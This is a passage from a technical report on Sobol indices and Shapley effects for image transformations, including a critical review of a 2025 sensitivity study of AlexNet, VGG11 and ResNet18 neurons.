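Adding up the shares of a transformation's variables can give a different result from merging the variables into a single player first, as in the example of the program that blurs and erases. With independent inputs, an interaction among three variables is divided equally, so each variable gets a third. If two of the variables belong to one transformation and the third to another, adding up the shares gives the first transformation 2/3 of the interaction and the second 1/3. If each transformation is a single player, each gets half.

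Suppose the two important parts of an object lie in the upper left and lower right quarters of a picture. A program flips the picture horizontally half the time. It then erases one quarter, choosing left or right and top or bottom independently and with equal probability. The classifier scores 0.5 if the erased quarter contains an important part and 0.9 if it doesn't.

Knowing any two of the three choices leaves both scores equally likely, so all the variance comes from the three-way interaction, and each choice has a Shapley effect of 1/3. Adding the effects of the two choices that control erasing gives 2/3 for erasing and 1/3 for flipping. But if the program draws a single number from 1 to 4 to pick the quarter, erasing and flipping get 1/2 each. Erasing looked twice as important in the first case only because the program used two choices to set the position of the erased quarter.

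The gap widens as one transformation gets more variables. Suppose erasing a rectangle takes five variables, a switch and four numbers, while greyscale takes only a switch. An interaction among all six variables would be split 5/6 to erasing and 1/6 to greyscale.

If the transformations are independent of each other, the error from adding up shares for any one of them is at most the fraction of the variance due to interactions between transformations. This is because variance that belongs to one transformation alone stays with it under either method. The fraction due to interactions is 1 minus the sum of the first-order indices of the whole transformations. In the earlier program that blurs and erases, it is 11/159, or about 7 per cent, and the two methods' results for erasing differ by less than 1 per cent of the variance. In the example with the flipped picture, it is 100 per cent.

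Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that the Shapley formula extends directly to groups of variables. When the question is about transformations, it is better to treat each transformation's variables as one group, which also leaves fewer players. Separate shares for each variable are useful for questions such as whether the position or the size of an erased rectangle matters more.

### Observing a variable and setting it

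Many of these disputes are about the difference between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain this difference using Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Observing that X_2 = x changes what one should believe about every variable related to X_2, while setting X_2 to x changes only X_2 and whatever it influences.

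In a camera, poor light causes noise. Suppose that darkness and noise each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that noise is 0.8 times darkness plus an independent remainder. An engineer could learn the noise level by measuring it, or set it with a filter that leaves every picture equally noisy. The measurement also gives information about the light, but the filter doesn't make the scene any brighter. The table shows the results for a network whose output follows darkness alone and for one whose output follows noise alone:

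| Per cent of the output variance | Output follows darkness | Output follows noise |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by learning the noise level | 64 | 100 |
| Removed by setting the noise level | 0 | 100 |
| Removed by learning the darkness | 100 | 64 |
| Removed by setting the darkness | 100 | 64 |
| Shapley effect of noise | 32 | 68 |
| Shapley effect of darkness | 68 | 32 |
| Proportional marginal effect of noise | 0 | 100 |
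| Proportional marginal effect of darkness | 100 | 0 |

Learning the darkness level reduces the output variance as much as setting it does, because darkness influences noise and nothing influences both. For noise, the two reductions differ if the output depends only on darkness. Learning the noise level then reduces the variance by 64 per cent and setting it by 0 per cent. The Shapley effect of noise is 32 per cent, which matches neither figure.

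The last column shows a weakness of proportional effects. Darkness has a proportional effect of zero because the network doesn't respond to it directly, but better lighting would remove 64 per cent of the variance by reducing the differences in noise. An engineer who used proportional effects to decide what to control would therefore not improve the lighting.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that explanations of a model's predictions should average the unknown variables over their ordinary distribution, whatever the values of the known ones. For sensitivity analysis, this amounts to drawing all the variables independently, each from its own distribution. Every measure is then zero for a variable that does not affect the network's output.

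With observational data, the effect of setting a variable can be hard to estimate. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that an analyst can learn a conditional expectation by training a model on the data, whereas expectations under an intervention usually require knowledge of the causes. The two expectations are equal in some cases, for example if the variables being set have no causal path to either the output or the variable under study. Image transformations mostly avoid this difficulty because the analyst can set any variable in the program and run the network.

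But some settings produce pictures that never occur otherwise. Consider again the program that never both blurs and erases, with three equally likely combinations and scores of 0.9 for an untouched picture and 0.7 for the others. Its blurred pictures score 0.1 lower on average than the rest. To find the effect of setting the blur switch, the analyst keeps erasing on a third of the time in both cases, so some pictures are both blurred and erased:

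| Score with both transformations | Average with blur set on | Average with blur set off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.833 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.333 |

If the two transformations don't interact, setting the switch gives the correct effect of blur, 0.2, whereas observation gives 0.1. But the result depends on the network's score for a kind of picture that may never occur in use. Verdinelli and Wasserman describe a related problem with observational data, where the output for combinations with few or no observations has to be extrapolated from a fitted model. An analyst who can run the network can measure the output for such pictures, but still has to decide whether it matters.

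*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the two approaches should depend on the application. Someone debugging a network should set the variables to see how it responds, while someone who wants to know when it will do badly in use should observe them.

### Matching the measure to the question

Iooss and Prieur list four aims of sensitivity analysis: finding the variables whose uncertainty is most worth reducing, finding those that one can hold constant, reducing the output variance to a target level, and finding what produces outputs in a particular region. When the inputs are dependent, each aim needs its own measure, and the input distribution matters as much as the measure's formula.

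| Question | Measure | Input distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Which condition best predicts the output by itself? | First-order index | As in use |
| Which condition is most worth controlling? | Drop in variance after setting it | As in use, with the other conditions responding as they would in reality |
| Which variables can a prediction leave out? | Total index of the whole group to be dropped | As in use |
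| What does the network respond to? | Sobol indices or Shapley effects | Independent |
| How does the variance in use divide among the conditions? | Shapley effects, together with both Sobol indices | As in use |
| Which conditions accompany wrong answers? | Shapley effects for an output of 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right | As in use |

Iooss and Prieur say that Shapley effects can't show which variables to fix to reach a target variance, even with independent inputs, because each effect includes contributions from other variables. In the weld experiment, for example, the Shapley effect of brightness was 0.287, but fixing brightness would remove only 17 per cent of the variance on average.

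A small Shapley effect is evidence that a variable is unimportant, but a large one doesn't show that the network needs it. Iooss and Prieur recommend using Shapley effects to decide which variables to ignore, because an effect close to zero means that the variable contributes little through either interaction or dependence. Herin and colleagues object that a variable the network doesn't use can still have a large effect.

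A variable's total index is at most d times its Shapley effect, where d is the number of variables. The Shapley effect is the variable's average credit over all orders of the variables. The variable comes last in 1/d of these orders, where its credit equals its total index, and its credit in the other orders is never negative. With eight variables and a Shapley effect of 0.01, leaving the variable out of a prediction therefore adds an error of at most 8 per cent of the output's variance. This limit applies only to dropping one variable. If the inputs were a hundred exact copies of one variable, each would have an effect of 0.01, but dropping them all would lose all the information they carry about the output.

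An analyst who controls the program can often separate questions about the network from questions about its use by computing Shapley effects twice, once with independent variables and once with the distribution found in use. For the network that reacts to blur but not to sharpening, sharpening would get 0 in the first calculation and 0.32 in the second. The zero shows that the network ignores sharpening, and the 0.32 comes entirely from how often blur and sharpening occur together.

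## The 2025 experiment on AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18

In March 2025, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets published a study of whether parts of an image classifier specialise, much as some neurons in the brain respond mainly to faces or to movement. They transformed photographs in several ways at once and divided the variance in the activation of each neuron in the network among the transformations.

### Networks, transformations and accuracy

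The photographs came from ImageNet and covered 1,000 classes. The researchers tested trained versions of AlexNet and VGG11, which pass data through a plain sequence of layers, and ResNet18, which also has skip connections that carry data around some of its layers. They recorded activations at eight points each in AlexNet and VGG11 and at six in ResNet18. The last point in each network was the final layer, which has one output per class.

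The researchers split twelve transformations into a set of five and a set of seven. Before the sensitivity analysis, they applied each transformation on its own to the validation images and counted how often the network ranked the correct class first. Each image appeared three times, with different random settings if the transformation had any.

| Transformation | Random settings | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
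|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.3% | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| *First set* | | | | |
| Erasing a rectangle | Centre (two coordinates), size, aspect ratio | 39.7% | 58.7% | 57.1% |
| Sharpening | None (factor 1.5) | 55.9% | 68.6% | 69.4% |
| Rolling | Two shifts, up to a fifth of the image | 50.4% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| Greyscale | None | 34.0% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Gaussian blur | Width 0.1 to 2 | 45.1% | 58.0% | 61.9% |
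| *Second set* | | | | |
| Brightness | Factor 0.1 to 2.5 | 49.6% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Contrast | Factor 0.01 to 3.5 | 46.3% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Saturation | Factor 0.01 to 3.5 | 47.0% | 63.2% | 65.4% |
| Hue | Shift −0.5 to 0.5 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 55.3% |
| Horizontal flip | None | 56.2% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Rotation | −10 to 10 degrees | 49.1% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| Local blur | Angle, two axes and two shifts of an ellipse | 55.0% | 67.7% | 68.4% |

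Rolling shifts the image, and pixels that leave one side reappear on the opposite side. Local blur affects only an elliptical region near the centre.

Hue and greyscale transformations reduced the accuracy of all three networks the most, so all of them rely on natural colours. ResNet18 generally lost the smallest fraction of its accuracy. The clearest exception was erasing, where ResNet18 lost 18 per cent of its accuracy and VGG11 lost 15 per cent.

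### Different pictures for the two measures

The study computed the Sobol indices and the Shapley effects on differently transformed images. Every transformation in the Shapley runs had a switch that turned it on or off, but only sharpening, greyscale and flipping had one in the Sobol runs. The study therefore changed the measure and the input distribution at the same time. This criticism and the other checks of the comparison below are this report's analysis of the study's design and published tables, not findings by Kharyuk and colleagues.

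The blur example shows how much the distribution alone can matter when the network and the measure stay the same. If the program blurs every picture with a strength of 1 or 2, the number of points lost has a variance of 1/4. If it blurs only half of them, the variance is 11/16, because the difference between blurred and unblurred pictures now counts too. If other sources add a variance of 1 without interacting with the blur, the share for blur rises from 20 to 41 per cent.

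The two analyses also divided the variance among different numbers of variables. The Sobol analysis used 8 for the first set and 10 for the second. The Shapley analysis used 15 and 20, and the researchers merged the results by transformation. A fair comparison would compute both measures from the same pictures, with each transformation as one variable.

### Sensitivity at different depths

In all three networks, the first-order index of the class variable rises towards the output, while the contributions of the transformations tend to shrink. Training should have this effect, since a classifier has to recognise a television whatever its position or brightness.

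However, some deep neurons remain sensitive to simple transformations. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which tests every position in the picture for one feature, so the sensitivity of a channel forms a map. Kharyuk and colleagues show a channel near the end of VGG11's convolutional part that is strongly sensitive to erasing, and another deep in ResNet18 that is sensitive to rolling and local blur. In some cases, sensitivity increases with depth.

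The indices are shares of a neuron's variance, so they do not measure how much the neuron varies. The researchers found no connection between the neurons most sensitive to one transformation and those with the highest variance, or the highest standard deviation relative to the mean. Blur can therefore account for most of a neuron's variance even if the neuron is nearly constant. Finding the neurons that blur affects most would require multiplying each neuron's share for blur by its variance.

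The maps for greyscale and saturation provide some of the study's better evidence. Greyscale is the extreme case of low saturation, so a neuron that is sensitive to one should be sensitive to the other. The two transformations are in different sets, so their first-order indices and Shapley effects came from separate runs, but these were still strongly correlated across neurons in the early layers. In deeper layers greyscale correlated more with hue, and both correlations mostly faded towards the end of the convolutional part.

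To test how distinctive the maps were, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify which variable a map belonged to. They trained it on four fifths of the channels, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The classifier separated the variables well at the first recording point and less well in deeper layers. The maps for erasing stayed recognisable through the most layers, and those for the class variable became easier to recognise near the output.

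In another experiment, the researchers cut AlexNet and ResNet18 into segments and fed each segment the hue, saturation or brightness channel of the original pictures instead of the output of earlier layers. The segments' sensitivity patterns matched those of the same segments in the intact network no better than they matched those of other segments. They should have matched better if sensitivity came only from a segment's own weights, so the researchers conclude that it depends on both the data a segment receives and the layers before it. Patterns at different depths resembled each other more in ResNet18 than in AlexNet, possibly because skip connections carry distortions further.

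### The order of the transformations

In all three networks, the order of the transformations has a low first-order index and a low Shapley effect but a high total index. Kharyuk and colleagues conclude that order affects the activations subtly, through interactions with other variables. They cite the second-order indices as indirect support.

There must be some interaction between the order of the transformations, the shift and the rectangle's position, because together they determine which part of the object disappears. If the program erases a rectangle and then rolls the picture, the erased area moves with the picture, but if it rolls first, the area stays where the program put it.

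Redrawn images could produce the same pattern without any effect of order. As calculated earlier, picking a new image for every run raises every total index by v, the share of the variance that the listed variables leave unexplained. It raises each Shapley effect in the first set by only v/15 and does not change the first-order indices on average. With v = 0.6, a variable that has no effect at all would get:

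| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| First-order index | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.04 |
| Total index | 0.6 |

Whether this happened depends on whether the code uses the same image for runs that differ only in the order of the transformations. If it does, the high total indices are real.

The published results are enough to test whether redrawn images are the explanation, without running the networks again. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *[ILSVRC] Data for "Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks"*, provide the calculated indices, logs and sampled parameters, with a link to the code. Redrawn images would add the same v to all of a neuron's total indices, so v can't be much larger than the smallest of them. Redrawn images are therefore not the explanation if sharpening has a total index near zero in neurons where order has a high one, but they probably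 are the explanation if every variable has a high total index in those neurons.

Two of the researchers' observations suggest that redrawing doesn't fully explain the results. First, the program calculates second-order indices from covariances, which independently chosen images do not raise on average, so clear second-order indices for order would be evidence of a real effect. Second, the data set (training or validation images) had noticeable Shapley effects but negligible first-order and second-order indices. Redrawing adds the same v/15 to the data set as to the order, so it can't explain why only the data set shows this pattern.

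### Masking the sensitive neurons

To check that the indices described the networks' real sensitivity, the researchers damaged the networks by multiplying the activations in the convolutional part by a mask based on the sensitivity map for one variable. Some masks used the indices, or 1 minus the indices, as multipliers. Others multiplied the most sensitive 10 to 50 per cent of the activations by 0, 0.5 or 1.5.

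Each mask changed the network's accuracy. For every pair of an input transformation and a masking variable, the researchers calculated the rank correlation, across masks, between the network's accuracy on transformed pictures and its accuracy on untransformed ones. They expected the correlation to be lowest when the mask and the transformation matched. For example, changing the neurons sensitive to blur should affect accuracy on blurred pictures differently from accuracy on untransformed ones.

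First-order indices and Shapley effects did best on this test. With both, matching pairs tended to have the lowest correlations for Gaussian blur, greyscale, erasing and hue. Exceptions included blur on VGG11 and greyscale on ResNet18 with Shapley effects. For flipping, the correlation was close to 1 with every measure and network, so the test could not confirm the structured patterns of sensitivity to flipping.

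The maps of total indices were much less selective. In the second set, the elliptical patches caused by local blur appeared in the total-index maps of all the other variables. Kharyuk and colleagues suggest that this is because total indices include interactions. The definition supports this explanation, since an interaction between blur and erasing counts in full in both total indices, which makes the two maps more alike.

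Redrawn images would have a similar effect. Suppose that the true total indices in two neurons are as follows, and that redrawing adds 0.2 in the first neuron and 0.6 in the second:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, true value | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Erasing, true value | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Blur, with redrawn images | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Erasing, with redrawn images | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The true values show that a different neuron is more sensitive to each transformation. With redrawn images, the second neuron appears more sensitive in both maps, so a mask for blur would edit the same neuron as a mask for erasing.

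In either case, the poor selectivity of total indices doesn't make them a worse measure of sensitivity, because a variable that acts mostly through interactions has no distinctive map. The test also summarizes each damaged network's performance as one accuracy figure over all the classes. The researchers call this a strong averaging and say its limits were most apparent for ResNet18, the network most resistant to distortion.

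### The most sensitive classes

The final layer has one output per class, so its indices show which classes' scores depend most on each transformation. Kharyuk and colleagues list the top five according to first-order Sobol indices and according to Shapley effects. They left out total indices as too unspecific. For erasing on AlexNet, the lists are:

| Rank | First-order Sobol index | Shapley effect |
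|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screen, 0.06 | Rock python, 0.58 |
| 2 | Television, 0.05 | Magnetic compass, 0.54 |
| 3 | Monitor, 0.04 | Paperknife, 0.54 |
| 4 | Lighter, 0.03 | Maraca, 0.52 |
| 5 | Pedestal, 0.03 | Ladle, 0.51 |

The Sobol list makes sense because an erased rectangle looks like a blank screen. The researchers found the Shapley list hard to interpret because most of its classes contain no filled rectangles.

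The different pictures can explain part of the gap between 0.06 and 0.58. The Sobol design erased a rectangle from every picture, so its index for erasing covers only the rectangle's position, size and shape. The Shapley design also varied whether anything was erased. But both designs varied whether sharpening, greyscale and flipping were applied, and the Sobol and Shapley values for these transformations differ just as much. On AlexNet, the top five first-order indices for flipping are all 0.02, while the top five Shapley effects lie between 0.24 and 0.32.

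Interactions could explain a gap of this size, because Shapley effects include them and first-order indices do not. In that case the Shapley lists should still agree somewhat across networks. The networks learned the same classes from the same kind of photographs, so a class that is truly sensitive to erasing in one network has a good chance of being sensitive in another. With twelve transformations and three pairs of networks, there are 36 pairs of lists to compare for each measure. If each list were five classes chosen at random from 1,000, there would be about one match across all 36 pairs.

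| Comparison | Pairs of lists | Shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol lists of two networks | 36 | 15 |
| Shapley lists of two networks | 36 | 0 |
| Sobol and Shapley lists of the same network | 36 | 2 |
| Expected from random lists | 36 | 0.9 |

The Sobol lists agree with each other far more often than random lists would. Screen, television and monitor are in the top five for erasing on both AlexNet and ResNet18, and tree frog is in the top five for greyscale on all three networks. If the networks processed the same sampled pictures, they may share some sampling error, so the count of 15 could overstate the real agreement. The Shapley lists agree with each other, and with the Sobol lists, no more often than random lists would. The two matches between the measures are jigsaw puzzle for contrast on VGG11 and English springer spaniel for rolling on ResNet18.

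### Shapley effects and the number of variables

The size of the Shapley effects follows a pattern that has little to do with the networks. The next table shows the fifth-highest value for each transformation, next to the number of separate variables that the researchers merged to get it:

| Transformation | Variables | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First set* | | | | |
| Erasing | 5 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
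| Rolling | 3 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian blur | 2 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Greyscale | 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Sharpening | 1 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| *Second set* | | | | |
| Local blur | 6 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation | 2 each | 0.31–0.37 | 0.44–0.49 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Flip | 1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Within each set, a transformation with more variables has a higher value in every network. Accuracy losses don't follow this pattern. Changing the hue lowers AlexNet's accuracy by 22 percentage points and local blur lowers it by about one, yet local blur has the higher Shapley effects. Greyscale reduces accuracy far more than rolling does but ranks below it.

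Two known errors bias the results in this direction. Redrawn images would add more to the shares of transformations with more variables. Sampling error also tends to be larger when a transformation's share is the sum of several estimates, and choosing the top five of 1,000 classes tends to select estimates that are too high. VGG11 had the smallest sampling budget and has the highest values in every row, which fits the sampling-error explanation.

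These errors do not seem large enough to explain all of the inflation. On VGG11, sharpening has a Shapley effect of 0.48 for the score of the class "ram". Sharpening has a single variable, its switch, which is independent of the others, so its Shapley effect can't exceed its total index. If 0.48 were correct, at least 48 per cent of the variance in that score would remain when everything except the sharpening was known. That is hard to believe, because sharpening lowers VGG11's accuracy only from 68.9 to 68.6 per cent. Redrawn images could add at most 0.07 here, and sampling only 128 orders gives a standard error of at most about 0.04. Noise in the draws within each order would add to that error, but part of the inflation remains unexplained.

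These problems are not defects of Shapley effects themselves, and the same pictures might give sensible lists with enough samples and with the transformations merged first. The maps from the convolutional layers may also be more reliable than the lists of classes, because the masking test combined thousands of neurons, which partly cancels random errors.

Some of the Sobol lists are suspicious too. On VGG11, the class "cliff dwelling" ranks first for contrast, saturation, hue, flipping and local blur, with first-order indices of 0.12, 0.21, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.20. These add up to 0.89, which leaves only 0.11 for brightness, rotation, order, data set, class and all the interactions. The first-order formula subtracts the same average for every variable, so an error in that average would raise all five indices together. But with this network's 32,768 rows, the sampling error is only about 0.006,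 so such an error would need a cause other than chance.

The researchers' explanations of the lists do not settle which entries are real, because they fit insensitivity at least as well as sensitivity. They suggest that cliff dwellings appear for flipping because the pictures are hard to tell from their mirror images, but that would be a better reason for the score not to change. They also note that tree frog pictures are mostly green and that the network therefore seems not to rely on colour, although the score is listed as sensitive to losing colour.

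### The overlap test

Kharyuk and colleagues also tested the lists against the networks' predictions. They transformed the pictures, multiplied the activations most sensitive to that transformation by 1.5, and recorded the five classes the network then ranked highest. They compared these with the five most sensitive classes using the Jaccard index, which is the number of classes on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

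With the Sobol lists, some of the average overlaps were:

| Share of activations increased | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, erasing | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.101 | 0.137 |
| ResNet18, contrast | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.066 |
| ResNet18, hue | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| AlexNet, flip | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| ResNet18, erasing | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

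One shared class gives an index of 1/9, or 0.111, so an index of 0.137 means the lists share slightly more than one class on average. Two random lists would have an average index of about 0.003. Most of the other combinations of network and transformation are close to this random average, and saturation on ResNet18 and VGG11 is somewhat above it. The test therefore supports the Sobol lists for a few combinations and is inconclusive for most.

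Even the result for erasing on AlexNet has two possible explanations. The researchers attribute it to the mask pushing predictions towards the sensitive classes. But the input pictures also contained erased rectangles, which might lead AlexNet to predict "screen" or "television" without any mask. The overlap was highest when the mask changed the fewest activations, which could be because the mask reduces the overlap or because the most sensitive tenth of the activations are the ones that matter. Running AlexNet on the same erased pictures without a mask would distinguish between the two explanations.

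In ResNet18, a class's score can be sensitive to a transformation even if the network rarely predicts that class. The Sobol list for erasing includes screen, television and monitor, but the overlap is at most 0.006. Erasing apparently changes the scores of these classes without often raising them into the top five.

### Later work on robustness

Kharyuk and colleagues have extended the experiment to Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and link to a separate set of data for it.

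Three months after the original study, Bahr and colleagues published their Sobol analysis of the weld and emblem classifiers. Their weld experiment avoids the problem of redrawn images because all its runs transform the same photograph. They also sampled more efficiently by using a Latin hypercube, which divides each variable's range into equal-probability intervals and draws one value from each. The sample was enough to fit a degree-four polynomial in three variables, which has 35 coefficients. Such a polynomial would not suit neurons that respond abruptly.

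Other researchers have applied Sobol indices to errors inside a network. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) studies a ResNet-14 whose weights are stored as electrical conductances, to find which inaccurate conductances change its accuracy on CIFAR-10 the most. Without errors, the network's accuracy was 88.9 per cent. From 750,000 samples, the method estimated a first-order index for each conductance and discarded those below a noise threshold of 0.0000484. The 1,205 remaining indices added up to 0.28, so the other 72 per cent of the variance must come from interactions and from effects too small to separate from noise. The ten largest indices all belonged to the same layer. A similar threshold would have helped with the lists of sensitive classes, which always include five classes whether or not any class is sensitive.

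Other recent work on robustness also uses Shapley values, but with different players and value functions. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents I-ASIDE, which uses them to measure how much an image's frequency content contributes to a classifier's predictions. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail, and noise and blur affect the two differently. I-ASIDE's value function is based on information theory instead of explained variance. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) studies networks that recognise objects from sets of points in space. It uses the Shapley values of individual points to argue that these networks are fragile because they depend too much on a few points, and then trains networks to depend on those points less. Neither work calculates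 Shapley effects for transformation variables, so neither can confirm or correct the 2025 results for AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18.
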